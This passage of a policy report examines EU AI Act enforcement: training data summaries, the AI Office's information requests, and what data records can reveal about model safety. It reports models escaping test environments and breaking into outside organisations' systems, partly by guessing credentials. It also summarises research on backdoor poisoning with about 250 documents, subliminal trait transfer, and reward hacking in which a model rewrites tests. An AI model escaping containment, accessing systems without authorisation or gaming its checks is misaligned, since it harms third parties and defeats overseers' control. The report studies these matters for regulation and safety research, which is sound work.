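| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Refers readers to outside papers for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself, no version information |
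| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data, with the answer under another heading |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections and answers that do not address the question |

Microsoft's document had the most serious problems. In response to the template's question about public data, for instance, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

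These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader can learn about the model. Bria AI's summary scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, but the company trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The evaluators also worked only from the summaries, so they could not establish whether a clear and complete answer was true.

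The scoring involved some judgement. One evaluator graded each summary and a second checked the result, which is a weaker test than two people grading independently. One of the three authors leads AI policy work at the Mozilla Foundation, which had campaigned for a stricter template. Both points matter more for the grades than for the finding that the largest companies had published nothing, because those companies could have disproved that finding by linking to a published summary.

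Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can produce a good summary, wealthy laboratories can too. This is convincing as an argument about cost, but a small open-source project usually has fewer competitors to worry about and is a less attractive target for a lawsuit, so the large companies may have had other reasons to wait.

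### More summaries, but few details

The large companies began to publish training data summaries in the months before enforcement. Maynard, who built a dataset to compare the summaries, counted them for eleven models from seven providers in July 2026. The providers included Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

All three had published by 7 August. On that date, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and listed 20 models that seemed to need one but lacked it. The lab is part of Trinity College Dublin, and two of the January study's authors work there. The lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries and 46 missing ones by early December.

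The number of summaries doubled in those four months, but the share of models covered hardly changed. The lab had found summaries for about two-thirds of the models on its lists in August, and for a slightly smaller share in December. These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models and the list of models without summaries is preliminary. That list may also be too short, because the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei in August as Chinese companies without summaries, but none of their models appear on either December list.

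| Provider | Summaries graded by December | Usual grade for transparency | Usual grade for usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | C | D+ | 6 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Google lacks summaries for 14 models, partly because it publishes one document for a whole family, even when the models in it differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral write separate summaries. If a court accepted Google's approach, existing summaries might cover some of the 14 models.

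The most important omission in August was the list of domains. According to the AI Accountability Lab, no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for the largest ones. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Each version contains the pages collected at a particular time, so nobody can look up what a company copied without knowing the version. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

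These gaps make the summaries much less useful for safety. In the Larkfield example, the summary would lose the journals' websites, its only trace of virology research. The answers about synthetic data were also ambiguous, which makes it harder for outsiders to spot an unreleased model.

Some companies did not make clear what illegal content, if any, they had removed from their training data. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers could not tell whether it had used the method for the model in question. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

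A missing list of domains is among the easiest breaches for the AI Office to prove, since officials need only compare the published document with the template, which requires no access to the model or knowledge of machine learning. If the Office did not act on such omissions, companies would have little reason to expect closer questions about their confidential technical documentation, where missing details would matter more.

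### Why companies hold back

In December 2025, Open Future suggested that companies were buying time in "a game of chicken", each waiting for a competitor to publish the first full summary. It said they may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data.

The timing strongly supports the first explanation. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI published between Maynard's count in July and the lab's count on 7 August, and the only apparent change for them was the threat of a fine. Blankvoort and colleagues had already suggested in March that companies were exploiting the gap between the duty and its enforcement.

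The second explanation, that companies are embarrassed by how similar their data is, fits what they still leave out. They have named well-known collections such as Common Crawl but not the domains they crawled themselves, which would show how much their data overlaps. Fear of lawsuits would also explain this omission. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and a list of domains in Anthropic's summary could have helped Reddit's case. The lab found that no summary named any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Embarrassment explains that less well, because a company could name a disputed source without revealing how much its data resembles a competitor's.

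The summaries also appeared while voluntary disclosure was getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added companies and harder questions about data. Twenty indicators now cover how companies acquire and process data and what it contains, and for several of them a company must name the five largest sources of a given type. But companies also withdrew information they had once published. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

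No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test measures, so this omission makes published test results harder to trust.

Signatories of the code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies. The difference came mostly from information about how people may use their models, so it doesn't suggest that signing made companies more open about data. The index appeared before the AI Office could enforce the rules, and a later edition may show a stronger effect.

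The index and the lab's list give different impressions of some companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four of its models. IBM may have described its data in other documents without using the template. xAI tied for last with a score of 14 but has published two summaries, which received middling grades. A legal duty to use a fixed template can get a company to publish information when it would otherwise disclose almost nothing, though the company that discloses the most may not get credit for doing so.

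### Who received the August requests

Officials had planned for formal requests well before August. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted a question to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, about whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. She said that requests for information would become mandatory in August, as would access to models "where necessary". The Commission was therefore already presenting these powers as a safety tool.

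The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, but model providers have to answer them. Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request to a company that did not reply, and that the company would then risk a fine. The first round therefore seems to have been a fairly gentle use of a compulsory power.

Accounts of what the letters contained differ. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they went to two groups of developers. Certain developers of the "most advanced" models received the safety questions, which covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission left out some others because it had been in very close contact with them for months. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

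Other reports describe a single round of questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, wrote that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report in The Star, also mentions no division between recipients. In it, a Commission spokesman said the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

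These accounts could both be true if the AI Office asked all recipients the same questions under Article 53 and added a safety section for some. That would match the structure of the Act, which European Commission guidance describes as common duties for every provider plus extra ones for systemic-risk models. Mätzler represents providers, so he is well placed to know what their letters contained, and Virkkunen oversees the office that sent them. Neither account shows whether any company received only safety questions.

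If the AI Office's letter had cited both articles, the Office could more easily reuse an answer about filtered biology papers in a later safety case.

In both versions, the data questions have a wider reach than the Article 55 questions. A mid-sized developer that had published no summary was a natural target for a copyright request but would have had no Article 55 questions to answer. The inclusion of Asian companies is notable because, on 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

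The letters may have caused this improvement, but the threat of fines was also new, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Christoph describes a similar effect under the Digital Services Act, when online platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information. She had asked whether the AI Office would use requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. It chose to use them routinely, writing to more than 30 companies in the first month.

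The requests have not visibly made the summaries more informative. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received the same grades as the one for its older GPT-5.2. According to Virkkunen, the copyright letters went to companies that had published nothing or had not replied, so a company could probably avoid one by publishing a vague summary and replying to emails. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who called the requests a necessary first step but said that they "are not enough to enforce the AI Act" on their own.

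### The summer incidents and the October requests

The August requests followed several incidents in which AI models left their test environments and entered real computer systems. One was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

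The AI Office did not always learn of these events through the safety duties. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The case shows that officials also depend on companies' honesty to enforce the safety rules.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the Office judged them insufficient. The Office asked how the companies contain and test their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any EU-based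 organisations.

By then, the Commission was treating the incidents as a wider safety problem. It says it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of self-improving AI.

Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In August she had described the security questions mainly as being about preventing theft. The original letters may have covered both, but her emphasis had shifted towards the kind of failure seen in the summer incidents.

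As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Proceedings could eventually lead to fines, but the companies may first argue that the Act does not apply to what happened.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

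The companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened, and the AI Act exempts research activities. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment.

The Commission believes that it does, and told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pretraining run. On this view, a company must plan for the risk that a model will escape during a test, and it can breach that duty before anyone outside the company has used the model. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

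Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". A regulator can withdraw a product from sale, but it is less clear how that power applies to a model that nobody can buy.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model in January, the model breaks into a third party's server during a test in March, and the laboratory releases it in June. If the Commission is right, the laboratory should already have had safeguards in March, and the break-in could show that they were inadequate. If the duties begin at release, the AI Office could still ask in June whether the laboratory considered the break-in when it assessed the model's risks. The two readings differ most if the laboratory never releases the model, because it might then not have to explain the break-in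 to the Office if the duties begin only at release.

The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a model can cause harm before its release, as the summer incidents showed. The Act's wording gives more support to the narrower reading, and the research exemption would mean little if every serious test came under the safety duties. A court could perhaps distinguish research from real-world use by asking whether the company kept the model inside a closed environment. A test that reaches other people's computers looks more like real-world use, but the Act does not explicitly draw that line.

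Harshvardhan Pandit, who co-wrote the January study, suggested another approach to Soares. In the code of practice, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. The AI Office could check whether they kept those promises. Pandit also wants it to clarify what it might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. He said market restrictions are easier to evade, because a provider can say it has shut down the model and switched to another.

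Training data duties would not have helped much in this example under either reading, because the public summary would not be due until June. Under the Commission's reading, officials would have access to development from the first day of pretraining, but through the safety duties rather than the training data duties.

### Did the data questions lead to the safety questions?

The public record suggests that the two inquiries ran in parallel. The AI Office sent its first questions about data and about safety in the same week, so it cannot have based those safety questions on formal answers about data. It relied on Article 53 for the data questions and Article 55 for the safety questions. According to Virkkunen, it sent the data questions to companies because they had not cooperated on copyright, and the safety questions to companies because they had very capable models.

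Officials sent the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies' models had broken into other organisations and the documents the companies had volunteered did not explain enough. This shows how an inquiry can move from informal contact to compulsory questions, but every reported step concerned safety. The AI Office could have taken the same steps even if the Act had never required a summary of training data.

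Virkkunen said that the AI Office did not question some advanced developers after months of close dialogue with them, so earlier contact influenced whom it questioned. This is some evidence that relationships matter, but she did not say that the dialogue had begun with training data, and the two sides had plenty of other things to discuss after the revelations about Mythos. The relationship also replaced a formal demand, so it is not obvious that it helped the AI Office obtain more information.

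The data questions may still have made it easier for the AI Office to do safety work with companies it had never dealt with. To answer a request about its summary, a company has to decide whether its model is general-purpose and who in the company is responsible for it. Mätzler says that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have appointed a representative. If one of these companies later releases a dangerous model, officials will know whom to contact. The benefit would be modest, and nothing reported since August shows the Office using a contact in this way.

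A missing summary could also raise the question of whether two models are separate, which matters for safety. By December OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab pointed out in August that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Luna is the base model for Sol and the two are sufficiently alike. The AI Office could ask OpenAI under Article 53 whether Sol is a separate model. If OpenAI said yes, safety staff could ask for a separate account of Sol's risks. If it said no, they could ask why tests on one model were enough for the other.

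## What can training data tell a regulator about a dangerous model?

Training data records can help a regulator assess a model's knowledge, but they show much less about how it will behave. A model trained without material on growing viruses is unlikely to be good at the subject, so a record of what its developer removed is useful evidence. Whether the model will deceive a user or break into a server probably depends more on later stages of training, which a list of sources barely describes.

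Most of the public experiments use models far smaller than frontier models. To isolate the effect of some data, researchers have to train a model twice, once with the data and once without, and few outside the large companies can afford that at scale.

### Hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to see whether removing biology texts would keep them from learning about biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers used another AI model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology, then removed every training document containing at least two of the terms. This strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining. In a milder version, a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) reviewed the blocked documents in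 the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that overlap with what a weapon maker would need to know. Models can guess many of the answers, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores in other subjects did not fall.

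The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use a passage that contained the answer, and no safeguard in the study withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. A record of the filter is therefore evidence of the knowledge stored in a model, but not of what the model could do with a search tool. The filter's key terms also came from documents that accompany the study's test questions, which may make the filter look better than it would on a different test.

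An Anthropic experiment found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing. They found no significant drop on ordinary tests. They give the model's size only as "medium", and the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, so there was little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove.

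One study compared several ways of finding harmful documents. The classifier that scored highest on sample documents made the model slightly more knowledgeable about weapons when the researchers used it as a second check on the real training data. They suspect that the samples, which an AI model had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough. A filter's accuracy on samples is therefore weak evidence of its effect on a model, so regulators need to know how the filter changed the trained model.

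The choice of filter also matters a great deal. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant words, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing words reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing power for training by a factor of 7,000, while removing documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. A company could describe either filter in its technical documentation as "removing medical content", although removing words was more than 200 times as strong by this measure.

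Both filters became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model.

#### How long a filter lasts

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against relying on filters. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. But anyone who had the missing sequences could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning, which cost about $80 in computing time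 even for the largest model.

One group estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but argue that the dataset is the main obstacle. The harmless substitute they used, together with its accompanying tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The two groups therefore disagree less than their results suggest. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so a filter that removes them would delay an attacker only briefly, whereas practical expertise in making weapons is much harder to collect.

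The protein study also shows how a broad description of a filter can mislead. The 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins became much worse at predicting mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but its accuracy barely changed for the family that includes influenza. A company could truthfully report that it had removed every viral protein, and an official worried about pandemic flu would wrongly conclude that the filter had made the model much worse at predicting flu mutations.

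Training data filters matter most for models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove safeguards added after training. Yet many companies that release these models are exempt from keeping technical documentation.

#### What the record would need to contain

According to O'Brien and colleagues, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data by August 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how they checked that it worked. OpenAI, for example, said in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that outsiders cannot even tell whether the large companies do this kind of research (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

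A biosecurity official would want those four facts. The public summary contains none of them, and a provider can complete the technical documentation without stating how much data it removed or whether the model became less dangerous.

Even knowing only how much data a developer filtered out would help a regulator. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, removed 3 billion of 12 trillion tokens, or one in 4,000. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one document in 12. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ and the researchers deliberately removed too much. But the gap would give officials a reason to ask Larkfield what its filter had missed.

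The presence of dangerous material is harder to interpret. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary and concepts, so a list of keywords cannot separate them. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences, marking them during training and teaching the model to refuse questions about them. It finds that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject. If a company used this method, the virology papers a regulator found in its training data might be part of a safety measure.

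For many questions, officials should test the model directly without consulting training data records. But a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that removable safeguards are blocking it. A record of an effective training data filter makes the first explanation more likely, so it is most useful alongside a test.

### Poisoned training data

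Someone who wants to corrupt a model can plant harmful documents where its developer is likely to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents this takes. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to give each a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the behaviour was harmless gibberish.

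About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest models, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. More training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test models of frontier size, and a backdoor that makes a model sabotage its work might be harder to plant than one that makes it produce gibberish.

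Ordinary safety tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Data records ought to be more valuable as a result, but an inspector who read a random sample would almost certainly miss 250 documents hidden in 260 billion tokens, and the public summary is too general to reveal them.

Records are more useful once somebody has discovered a backdoor. Suppose a security researcher finds that a phrase makes Larkfield's model write faulty code. If Larkfield kept a log of each document's source, collection date and dataset version, its engineers could search for the phrase, find where it came from and warn other companies that had copied the same pages. The technical documentation need not include such a log, but the collection dates and dataset names in the public summary might help another developer work out whether it was exposed.

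The finer details should arguably stay confidential. A public list of every small site that a company copies would help rightsholders, but attackers could also use it to choose where to plant documents.

### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for testing AI models, are on the public web, so a developer can collect the answers along with the rest of its training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that scores then partly measure what the model has memorized.

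Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 50 of the test questions, it gets those right along with 90 of the other 150, and scores 70%. Nobody could tell from the score alone that ten of those points came from memory.

Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. Memorised questions about pathogens make it look more dangerous, which may cause officials to waste effort, while memorising the right responses to a test of refusing harmful requests makes it look safer. Contamination can also distort an experiment on filtering. If a filter removes leaked test questions along with the dangerous papers, the model's score may fall by more than its knowledge does.

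*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that removing exact copies of test questions from training data can leave paraphrases, discussions of the answers and synthetic data based on the questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models on data that included reworded test questions at the rate found naturally in training data. The models improved on other questions from the same test, but not on related tests. A company could therefore drop from a test every question that its model had seen, report the score on the rest and still overstate the model's ability.

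Outsiders cannot reliably detect contamination, the overlap between training and test data, from the model alone. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which is sceptical about AI in general, cites a review of 55 studies in which no method proved consistently reliable. The developer is better placed because it can search its own data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that no legislation yet requires developers of generative AI to address this overlap.

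The public summary has no entry for whether safety test questions appeared in the training data. A company might mention this in the technical documentation, under data curation or test results, but Annex XI does not explicitly require it. A short entry for each safety test could state how the company searched for the questions and what it found. Officials could also avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but they would need access to the model and people who can write good questions. Since the AI Office can evaluate few models itself, it will usually have to rely on the company's own test results and needs to know how far to trust them.

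### Traits that pass between models

The records discussed so far mostly concern knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small part of its data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Filtering may still work for some tendencies. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers, in the hope that the model would be less likely to try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more research on how the contents of a dataset affect a model's behaviour, which suggests that a regulator could infer little about behaviour from training data today.

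An experiment that Cloud and colleagues first published in 2025 poses a more basic challenge to the idea that inspectors can infer a model's behaviour from its training data. In the version that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on these numbers. An inspector who read every line of this data would have found no mention of cats, yet the student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

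Cloud and colleagues could not transfer a trait between models that had started training from different random values, and their theory suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. If so, a regulator would mainly need to know whether a company had trained a model on the output of another model with the same starting point. Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, but much less than within one model.

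*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most systematic comparison. It varied the models' starting values, training data, data order, size and architecture, and found that a preference for an animal could pass from teacher to student even when the two shared none of these. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. That share fell to 14% when the two had different architectures, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

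They also produced the effect without LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters, which answers the suggestion that the effect is a by-product of that method. Their models had at most about a billion parameters, and the traits were harmless, such as a fondness for bears. The result therefore does not establish that a dangerous goal would spread as easily between frontier models.

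One method Tang and colleagues tested is especially hard to capture in data records. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would give each possible next word. The teacher's trait still passed to the student. A list of such a model's datasets would mention some public web text and the student's own writing, but might omit the teacher. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this method, a form of distillation, after pretraining.

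Filtering the data by meaning may therefore not be enough, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. A regulator would learn more from a family tree naming every model that wrote or scored training data. The public summary's entry on synthetic data gives some of this information, but a company might read it as excluding a model that only scored another model's text.

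The record of a model's lineage would have to go back more than one generation. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues moved the statements about the animal from the end of each of the teacher's training documents to the start. The teacher still had about the same preference for the animal, but passed on much less of it to its student. Officials could not have predicted this difference by testing only the teacher.

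### Reinforcement learning and rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the behaviours that earned high rewards more likely. Much of the data in reinforcement learning is the model's own attempts, so the outcome depends on the tasks and the scoring rule as well as on any text the company collected.

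Suppose two companies buy the same 10,000 programming exercises. The first rewards its model whenever the finished program passes a set of automatic checks. The second does the same but deducts points if the model edits the checks. The first model may start rewriting checks because that is easier than fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn more generally that it can ignore restrictions to complete a task. The companies' lists of data sources would be identical, and both might read "programming exercises from a commercial supplier".

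A list of sources also omits how often the model was trained on each task, when the company stopped training, and whether staff noticed the cheating and changed the reward. An official trying to understand why a model broke out of a test environment would probably find these facts more useful than the names of the websites in its training data.

Shen and colleagues write that no transparency requirement covers the design of the training algorithm, and warn that a company can change a model's behaviour by changing the algorithm and leaving the data as it is. This is true of the public summary, but the technical documentation is a partial exception, because Annex XI requires the provider to explain its training methods and main design choices, including what it designed the model to optimise for. A company could meet that requirement with a sentence about "helpful and accurate answers", so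 the AI Office would have to ask follow-up questions. Those questions would be about design, which weakens the claim that data duties in particular help regulators understand frontier development.

### Why a better list may not be enough

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a longer list of contents would still not explain why companies chose those contents. For instance, outsiders do not know how companies' crawlers choose which pages to visit first, although research on crawlers suggests that their choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Companies also write their documentation afterwards and present a series of improvised decisions as an orderly process, so readers cannot see which decisions were open to dispute.

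Larkfield's biosecurity staff may have kept half of the virology papers because they judged them harmless. Or they may have wanted to remove them all, but the product team objected because the model became worse at biology. A regulator would see the same dataset in either case, but only the second would suggest that the company puts performance ahead of safety.

Orr is writing about public disclosures. The technical documentation must give reasons for the main design choices, but companies may still tidy up those explanations after the fact. To check them, officials would have to request records from the time of the decision, such as filter settings, test results and internal messages, and show that they needed these to assess compliance. Officials can also give reasons too much weight. If a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, the company must deal with that ability whatever its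 staff's reasons were.

Shen and colleagues criticize data transparency policy more broadly, identifying three fallacies they call the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

**The specification gap** is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. The researchers match each aim with the least information that would serve it. For example, an author who wants to know whether a company used a particular book needs to be able to search the dataset, because a general description is not detailed enough. Checking whether data represents the population requires a large random sample or the whole dataset. Their table covers privacy, data quality, copyright, valid testing and the treatment of data workers, but has no separate entry for catastrophic misuse.

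An official needs only a description to learn whether a company used a safety filter on its training data, but needs to see documents to find out what the filter missed. A random sample would contain very few relevant documents, so a sample of those the filter only just accepted would be more useful.

The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring accurate information and getting it. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the responsible agencies later gave up on random sampling. Training data is harder to check than food. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carrot, but an inspector with access only to a model usually cannot prove that it was trained on a particular document. Shen and colleagues also warn that policing disclosures can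 divert staff from worse misconduct, which supports critics who want the AI Office to concentrate on the most capable models.

The EU has gone further than California in closing this gap, since California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. But the AI Office still depends on the company for most of its information about data. Shen and colleagues suggest cryptography research as a partial remedy. A company could compute a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and give the fingerprint to the regulator, which could later check that the company had not altered the files. The fingerprint alone would not prove that the company had trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. Methods that might prove this are still a research problem.

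**The impact gap** occurs when accurate information changes nothing. Consumers may not understand it, or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also adapt in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. AI developers could respond similarly by stating that their data "may include" hazardous material, which would protect them legally but be useless to a biosecurity specialist.

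This last criticism applies least to a confidential file for a regulator. The AI Office needs a few experts who can recognise a worrying answer and use their legal powers, not millions of consumers who will read the technical documentation and change their habits. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends designing disclosures by first asking who will read them and what decisions they will inform. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, so the two writers are not neutral about the value of disclosure. Their approach still addresses the specification and impact gaps, but it does little about enforcement, because a developer can give a false answer to a well-designed question.

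### Matching safety questions to records

| Safety question | Most useful record | In the public summary? | In the technical documentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have knowledge useful for making weapons? | What the company filtered out, how much, and the effect on the model | No | The method, but not necessarily the amount or effect |
| Has someone planted harmful documents? | A log of sources, collection dates and dataset versions | Only large sources and general dates | Provenance and checks on sources, but no log |
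| Can officials trust the test scores? | The results of a search for each test's questions in the data | No | Only if the provider chooses to mention it |
| Could the model have inherited traits from another? | Every model that wrote or scored its training data | Models that generated data, with less detail on unreleased ones | Provenance, but no full family tree |
| Why does the model cheat or ignore restrictions? | Reinforcement learning tasks, rewards and changes to them | No | Training methods and aims, possibly in general terms |

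Four additions to the technical documentation would help most:

- **Filtering results:** the amount of hazardous material removed in each subject, with test scores for a pair of small models trained with and without it.
- **Test overlap:** how the company searched for the questions from each safety test, including reworded versions, and what it found.
- **Model ancestry:** every model that wrote or scored training data, and the share of the data that each one affected.
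- **Rewards:** the main reinforcement learning tasks, how the company scored them, and any cheating that led it to change the scoring.

The Commission could add these entries by amending Annex XI. They would matter most for models like Larkfield's, which the safety duties do not cover.

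## Could the lawsuit against California's training data law weaken safety disclosure laws?

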